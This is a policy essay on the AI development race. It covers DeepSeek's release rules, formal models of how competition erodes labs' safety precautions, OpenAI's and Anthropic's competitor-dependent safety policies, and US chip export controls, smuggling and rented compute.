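DeepSeek's risk management policy requires it to test a model without its own service's filters before publishing the weights. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary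 promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

Because the levels are relative, what DeepSeek may publish depends on its competitors. If a careless developer publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model may fall to L1 and face fewer checks. If the leading American companies slowed down, DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner and would have to prove more before publishing. So on paper, an American slowdown would make DeepSeek more careful about releasing weights. It could still train stronger models and, with separate approval, sell access to them.

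### The rush that followed

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. The big technology companies did not change their minds about investing heavily. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion that year, and Amazon about $100 billion.

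Sam Altman said on the day of the crash that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to its new competitor. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later. But it had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so the timing isn't evidence that R1 made the company hurry.

R1 had a clearer effect on what American companies released. Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, and in August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It had postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests. Competition from DeepSeek probably encouraged OpenAI to publish the weights, which it couldn't take back once they were released, but the company still took extra time to test them.

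Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. In March, OpenAI cited it as evidence that the American lead was narrowing, in a submission that also asked the government for relief from state AI laws. Others wanted tighter rules, mostly for DeepSeek itself. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on AI trade and joint research with China, Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app, and several governments barred it from official devices. Few of these measures would have made any developer test its models more carefully, and downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms still rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and CAISI's report that September.

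The prediction that others would speed up has the weakest support of the four. Executives and officials talked more about speed, but American companies were already racing one another before R1, and nobody has shown how much R1 sped them up.

### Methods, chips and borrowed answers

DeepSeek's own inventions explain part of its success. V3 contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few for each word, which saves computation. DeepSeek also found ways to compress what the model keeps in memory and to train it with less precise arithmetic. DeepSeek published these methods, so American developers could learn from them too.

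DeepSeek also had good chips. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted their sale in 2022, and the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 were legal to buy until late 2023. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had "never been the problem" and blamed American chip bans instead. His complaint suggests that the controls hurt the company, though not enough to prevent V3.

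The most disputed cause is distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which could be a sign of deliberate copying, but could also be because ChatGPT's answers are all over the internet. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's explanation that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. That denial does not cover the later stages of training, where distillation is especially useful.

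In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek had used fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, and that some of these had Claude grade answers, which a developer can use to train a model by reinforcement learning. The accusation concerns work after R1, so it does not show how much R1 relied on American models. For R1, DeepSeek could not simply copy o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI hid it from users.

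### Following leaders that never stopped

The causes matter because they determine what DeepSeek would have done if the American companies had slowed down. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept releasing better models throughout 2025, so DeepSeek could study their products, read what they published and perhaps train on their models' answers.

DeepSeek's release dates can't show how much it depended on the leading labs. CAISI found that Chinese models tend to be about eight months behind the frontier. In the simpler version of Gan's formula, a follower eight months behind that gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion would need about 16 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. One that gets 20 per cent from diffusion would need only about nine. But as long as the leader keeps moving, both followers stay eight months behind, so their release dates would look the same.

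R1 therefore shows that a lead can be short, but not how quickly a pause would erase it. The same problem affects the other predictions. Nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have spent more on safety if its models had been the most powerful in the world, or whether American companies would have reacted to R1 the same way if they had already agreed to slow down.

A sudden loss of access to American models would better test how much DeepSeek and other Chinese developers depended on copying them. If American companies' crackdown on distillation works, and Chinese progress slows sharply while chip supply stays the same, the Chinese developers probably depended heavily on copying. But in 2026 the crackdown coincided with changes in export controls, so a slowdown would be hard to attribute to either one.

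## Whether competition makes every developer less careful

It is hard to tell whether competition from DeepSeek made American companies less careful. The answer matters because the earlier comparison of risks mostly treated each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe as fixed, and competition may raise it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes one of the earliest models of such a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

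A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

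se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they dislike them more, or when skill matters less than cutting corners. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
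| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. In some cases, though, knowledge lowers the risk. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk with two teams is 42 per cent when they know each other's capabilities and 56 per cent when each knows only its own.

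The version in which everyone knows everything also has a result that supports the case for keeping what Aschenbrenner calls a healthy lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Doing so is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. It will therefore let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without the runner-up undercutting it, while one that is a full point ahead can choose complete safety.

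The same formula gives less reason to fear the leader dropping out. In a field of three or more, the gap between second and third place is on average as large as the gap between first and second, so the new leader would be about as careful, on average, as the old one. But all the teams in this model weigh disaster the same way, and none is inherently careless. So although the model can explain why competition makes everyone cut corners, it can't show what happens when a reckless developer replaces a cautious one.

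### A prize for one and a risk for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models a race between three laboratories in one country. As in the earlier model of a follower, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest, development would take 69 months and carry a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

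Only the figures for the common rule are findings. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, then worked out how strong competition would have to be for them to do that.

The three laboratories race for two reasons. First, arriving early makes a laboratory more likely to win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe would ruin all three laboratories, but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

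Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H). Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by at least r, the monthly discount rate, because waiting only postpones profits. A racing laboratory will accept the month only if it lowers H by

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is 0.75 per cent + 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. Racing laboratories therefore demand 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the common rule requires.

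| | Compute spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race in which each laboratory counts everyone's losses | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule, both because laboratories compete for a prize and because they ignore losses to others. Removing the prize first lowers risk by 63 points. If each laboratory first has to count everyone's losses, risk falls by 42 points, and removing the prize then lowers it by the remaining 27. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the damage will run much larger risks for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference.

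That share depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the prize explains 44 per cent on average, and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. If the full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes laboratories choose to spend half their compute on research. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

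### When one laboratory holds back

Gan then lets one laboratory restrain itself while the other two respond as their interests dictate.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same | Part of the joint benefit it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

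If one laboratory almost stops its research, the total risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is a large reduction, but only about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the restrained laboratory, and the other laboratories' response adds only about 4 percentage points. By Gan's method of combining the laboratories' risks, the total would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the other laboratories' risks had stayed at 50 per cent.

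The rivals slow down because each now has roughly an even chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. Leakage is therefore negative. But Gan shows that when one laboratory slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. The threshold is three times for three laboratories and eight times for four. A slight slowdown by one laboratory in a crowded industry could therefore make its competitors speed up, even if a near-halt by one of three would not.

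This result is evidence against the rival argument only when the companies are similar. Gan assumes that all three laboratories are equally dangerous at the same speed, and that the winner gains money but not the power to stop or dominate the others. Under these assumptions, the careful developer's restraint can't do harm by putting a more dangerous developer in charge.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. Since the Accord does not limit speed, a laboratory gains as much from racing after signing as before. The Accord's audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the racing risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Part of the benefit is lost because the laboratories would put all their remaining compute into capability research. If a common rule also set the pace,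 the risk would be 4 per cent.

The last step is unrealistic because companies in the model earn no income from customers during the race, and so lose nothing by abandoning them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on income from customers. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much faster real companies would race after improving their safety work.

Gan's more surprising result is that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and Gan leaves out the foreign rivals who would also read the findings.

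### More competitors and credible promises

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that competition makes firms less careful. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Competition has a similar effect in Gan's model, where two laboratories would put 11 per cent of their compute into research, with a 53 per cent risk, while four or five would put in as much as they could, with an 81 per cent risk.

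Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain number of firms, companies race even though each expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is the rival argument, and every firm in the industry would make it. Each may be right that quitting would not save it, but all would be better off if they could agree to stop.

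According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. This is more hopeful than Gan's view of what one company can do. The two models differ partly in what restraint means. In Gan's model, companies keep their safety spending fixed and choose only their speed, whereas in the other, a company that slows down moves resources to safety. In both models, rivals have to believe that the restraint will last.

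*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that respond to each other over time. Safety knowledge improves at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a growing or constant risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm can race, pause or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

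Full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If the risk beyond the safe level is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep up a joint slowdown.
- Between that threshold and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. The firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.
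- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not. A leader would then gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

If g is one half, α is 2, β is 1 and time is measured in years, a year at full speed would multiply a firm's own profit by about seven. The firms would race unless the annual risk of disaster exceeded 39 per cent, and racing would remain stable up to 63 per cent. Firms that care only about profit may therefore accept enormous risks before competition pushes them towards caution. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also care about harm to others would slow down at lower levels of risk.

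In the middle range, a leader can find out what its rival will do by slowing down first. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a small lead and a steadily growing risk. If the leader slows down and lets the follower catch up, but the follower keeps racing, the leader ends up 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. If the follower also slows down, their formulas imply the leader ends up about 7 per cent better off. On those figures, slowing down is worth trying if the leader sees more than about a one in six chance that the follower will do the same. Irving's plan, in which one company stops for a while and resumes if nobody follows, is a similar bet.

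### Whether rivals should know how advanced each other's models are

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh, however, treat secrecy as the problem, because if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, one can race in secret and build a lead before the other reacts. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the firm racing in secret would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. When risk is in the middle range, pacing breaks down if the delay is too long.

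The two results differ because the teams in the older model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what they learn. Information can only tell them how close the race is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that revealing capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on whether rivals turn out to be far apart. AI companies make new decisions every few weeks, so the model with repeated choices is closer to their situation. In that model, Amodei's embedded evaluators would be useful for revealing whether a company was secretly speeding up, as well as for checking safety. If no company had promised to slow down, though, the same information might only show a company that its rival was close behind.

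### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that decision-makers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as competing technology companies.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 points each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each time. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the players split them if they were level.

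A winner could also lose all its earnings from the game. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Yet after the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both of the riskier versions, compared with 64 per cent in the least risky one.

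Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent version later and found their main results by exploring the data, which makes chance findings more likely.

The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was whether the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the main analysis, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. That would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. A different analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, found a weaker effect that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

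The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices has less support. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In simpler analyses, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because choosing it often had put them ahead.

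The experiment is only loosely comparable to AI development. The players risked a few pounds of their own and could not harm anyone else, and two Unsafe players earned more in each round than two Safe ones. A company's leaders have far more at stake and face pressure from regulators, staff and the public. Still, the results suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness even when it is likely to cost them a lot. If they copy caution as readily, a developer that visibly slows down may have more influence than it has in Gan's model.

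### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have also made their safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

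OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep the more protective safeguards.

The last condition gives little protection on its own, because it is relative. If two companies had the same clause and each only had to stay slightly safer than its least careful competitor, every new careless release could lower the standard for both. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but a company could argue that once one dangerous system is available, a second adds little danger. This is the rival argument applied to safeguards instead of speed, and OpenAI would be the one judging whether it was true. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should at least know if it happens.

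OpenAI adopted the clause before it had faced the situation the clause was meant for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explained that even the company's most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By August 2026, OpenAI was slowing work on Astra because of such a risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) had written that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

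Anthropic's policy has changed further. The original version set capability levels and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the policy as requiring this "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The policy allowed for loosening these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Its second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival's models posed a serious risk because they lacked equivalent safeguards.

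The February 2026 version dropped the duty to pause, and the remaining promises to delay depend partly on what competitors do. Semafor reported that a board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The July version still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

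OpenAI's clause lets it do less on safety if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's promise requires it to wait if its closest rivals have contained their risks and it has not. Of the two policies, only Anthropic's gives competitors some reason to improve their safeguards, since doing so could oblige Anthropic to slow down.

These changes are the most direct evidence that competition weakens what companies promise, because the companies themselves cite competition as a reason. But when Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it also wanted to fix shortcomings it had found over two years and make its decisions more transparent. A company may also prefer to blame competitors when it drops a promise that has become burdensome.

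Weaker promises have not always meant less caution. OpenAI slowed down in August although Anthropic did not, and Anthropic delayed its training run in November, nine months after giving up its duty to pause. But in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. A rival can rely less on a delay that a company can end whenever it likes than on a rule that would have forced the company to stop.

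## Whether chip controls can hold a rival back

A leader that can't rely on its rivals' promises can try to limit their resources. Governments can restrict compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs) more easily than any other input. A training method can spread in a paper or a conversation, but a frontier data centre contains many thousands of chips, can draw as much power as a city and is visible in satellite photographs. The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Three companies supply nearly all the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States and a few allies can therefore cut a country off from most of the world's supply.

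### How fewer chips buy time

Chip controls slow the part of a follower's progress that comes from its own research. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower needs four times the chips to work twice as fast. By the same rule, halving its compute slows its research by only 29 per cent. Applied to Gan's simpler catch-up formula, with a follower six months behind, the rule gives these catch-up times in months:

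| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Present compute | Half the compute | A quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.1 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 9.1 | 12.2 |

Halving the follower's compute gives the leader a little over two extra months, and cutting it to a quarter gives four to five and a half months. Controls already in force for years would also have widened the lead before the halt, so the full benefit could be larger, especially against a rival that does most of its own research.

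Controls take time to work because a rival keeps the chips it already has. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. Even with no new chips, a follower would take a year to fall to a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, at which point its research would run at half speed. A government that wants room for a pause therefore has to restrict chips well before the pause begins.

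Compute may also matter more as AI takes over AI research. A lab's chips would then determine how many automated researchers it could run, and a rival that copied a model would still need chips to run it.

### From the first controls to the rules of December 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which stayed just inside the limits. A year later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with a new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips.

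Policy was less steady after that. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, another chip weakened for the Chinese market, but in July it agreed to allow them. That December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

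The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January. Officials had presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, but would now judge each application on its merits. Its conditions capped a product's shipments to China at half the volume shipped to users in the United States.

Beijing was slow to buy the chips, and Lawfare described it as both approving and throttling imports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China by December 2026, though it had made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

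The United States tightened its chip controls again in 2026. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that the licence requirements had covered Chinese companies' foreign branches since November 2023. On 19 November a new rule extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Officials also feared that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand would end up in China, so the rule required licences for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

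Congress may go further. Amodei's November essay asked it to pass three bills, which Mowshowitz also supports:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
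- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the Senate planned to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill. The campaign group that published the article favours the bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

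### China's chips and data centres

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

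A ratio of fourteen to one between two sites overstates the difference between laboratories, which can use several sites and rent chips abroad. Parrack's estimate of a 3.5-fold gap between an American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart is more relevant to catching up. The controls did not cause all of that gap. American companies have more money to spend, Chinese chipmaking was already behind in 2022, and Beijing has refused some chips that Washington was willing to sell.

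Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough for some AI work. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' questions is easier to spread over many weaker chips than training a large model is, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training. But using Huawei chips to serve customers can free Nvidia chips for research.

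### Smuggled and rented chips

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Feith (2026), a former national security official, had told the Senate Banking Committee in June that smuggling and loopholes seemed to have let "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology reach China.

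The best available figure, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips, five times as many as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. On that estimate, smuggling has been a major source of Chinese compute. Location tracking could help curb it, and Nvidia has said it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American audits.

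Chinese companies have also been able to get around the controls legally by renting time on restricted chips in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The November rule requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s.

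That limit is tiny by frontier standards but not negligible. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which had the same rating and would have exceeded the limit nearly threefold. With only 760, it could still have trained V3 in about five months instead of two. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large training run across several sites.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut their access, so the main effect is still to come. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and serving customers from abroad. Morrison Foerster warns that some of the government's claims about earlier rentals are open to legal challenge.

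Huawei has also obtained chips from Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main components of Huawei's AI chips for buyers acting as fronts. When officials have not approved the designer of an advanced chip, they now presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip, and the November rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

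Chipmaking equipment could matter more in the long run, since one machine can make chips for years. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, so Chinese factories are still buying a lot. The MATCH Act would restrict this trade, but its sponsors have softened it. An earlier draft banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would allow it with American permission.

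### Doing without the chips

Better methods reduce the number of chips a rival needs. If the cost of matching a given model keeps falling fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model after about 20 months. If the leader has 3.5 times as much compute, which is Parrack's ratio, it would take about 11 months. Most estimates put Chinese models less far behind than that, so their developers probably have better methods, more chips than outsiders know about or substantial help from copying. Limiting compute delays a follower, but the delay shrinks if the leader stops and the follower's methods keep improving.

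Distillation requires access to a leader's model and far less compute than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Stealing the model could require even less compute. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put some weights under export control, and the November rule removed that category, though a licence requirement would have done little to stop theft. Laboratories have to prevent theft themselves, and chip controls can only limit how many copies of a stolen model a rival can run.

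### A careless competitor at home

Export controls do not restrict the rivals that could overtake an American company soonest, because those rivals are also American. If Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI could keep buying as many chips as they can afford. The controls may even help them, because chips are scarce and those Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to other buyers. The January rule was meant to have this effect, since it allowed exports only if they did not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.

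Colossus 2 belongs to a company run by Elon Musk, whose xAI scored lower than the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. A policy that holds China back while leaving American companies unrestricted therefore protects a careful country's lead, but it doesn't stop a less careful American company from overtaking a careful one. Only domestic law or an agreement among the companies could do that.

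### Leverage or provocation

Opponents of the controls say the policy pushes China to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies that cannot depend on Nvidia have good reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips improve as its sales grow. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips fits this argument. But Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal long before 2022, and its restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 suggest it will protect Huawei even when American chips are available. The chip controls probably speed up Chinese chipmaking somewhat, while limits on chipmaking equipment slow it down.

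The value of chip controls depends on when the United States needs its lead. If the most dangerous systems arrive within two or three years, as Amodei fears, China has little time to replace Nvidia, and the controls do most of their good before it can do so. If those systems are 15 years away, the controls may leave the United States facing an independent Chinese chip industry that it can no longer restrict.

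The other objection is that the controls make a joint slowdown harder to agree on. In July Beijing denounced the plan to attach the three bills to the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power that follow, as a cause of war. Chip controls are an attempt to make growth uneven. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a joint slowdown proposed by the government behind the controls was meant to keep China permanently in second place.

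Supporters reply that China has less reason to negotiate if it can get the chips anyway. Amodei would keep the controls during talks, which would give Washington something to offer in return for restraint. A shortage of chips could also make an agreement easier to enforce. In Gan's model, deterring a follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring if it had as much compute as the leader, because cheating would let it catch up so quickly.

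The United States has not really tested this leverage. It has relaxed controls in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue, without publicly asking for any limit on frontier AI. The AI OVERWATCH Act could make it harder to trade chips for such limits, because a president could not offer Blackwell chips while the ban lasted, and Congress could block other licences. It might also make the American position more believable, since Beijing could no longer hope to get the chips by lobbying the White House or waiting for another reversal.

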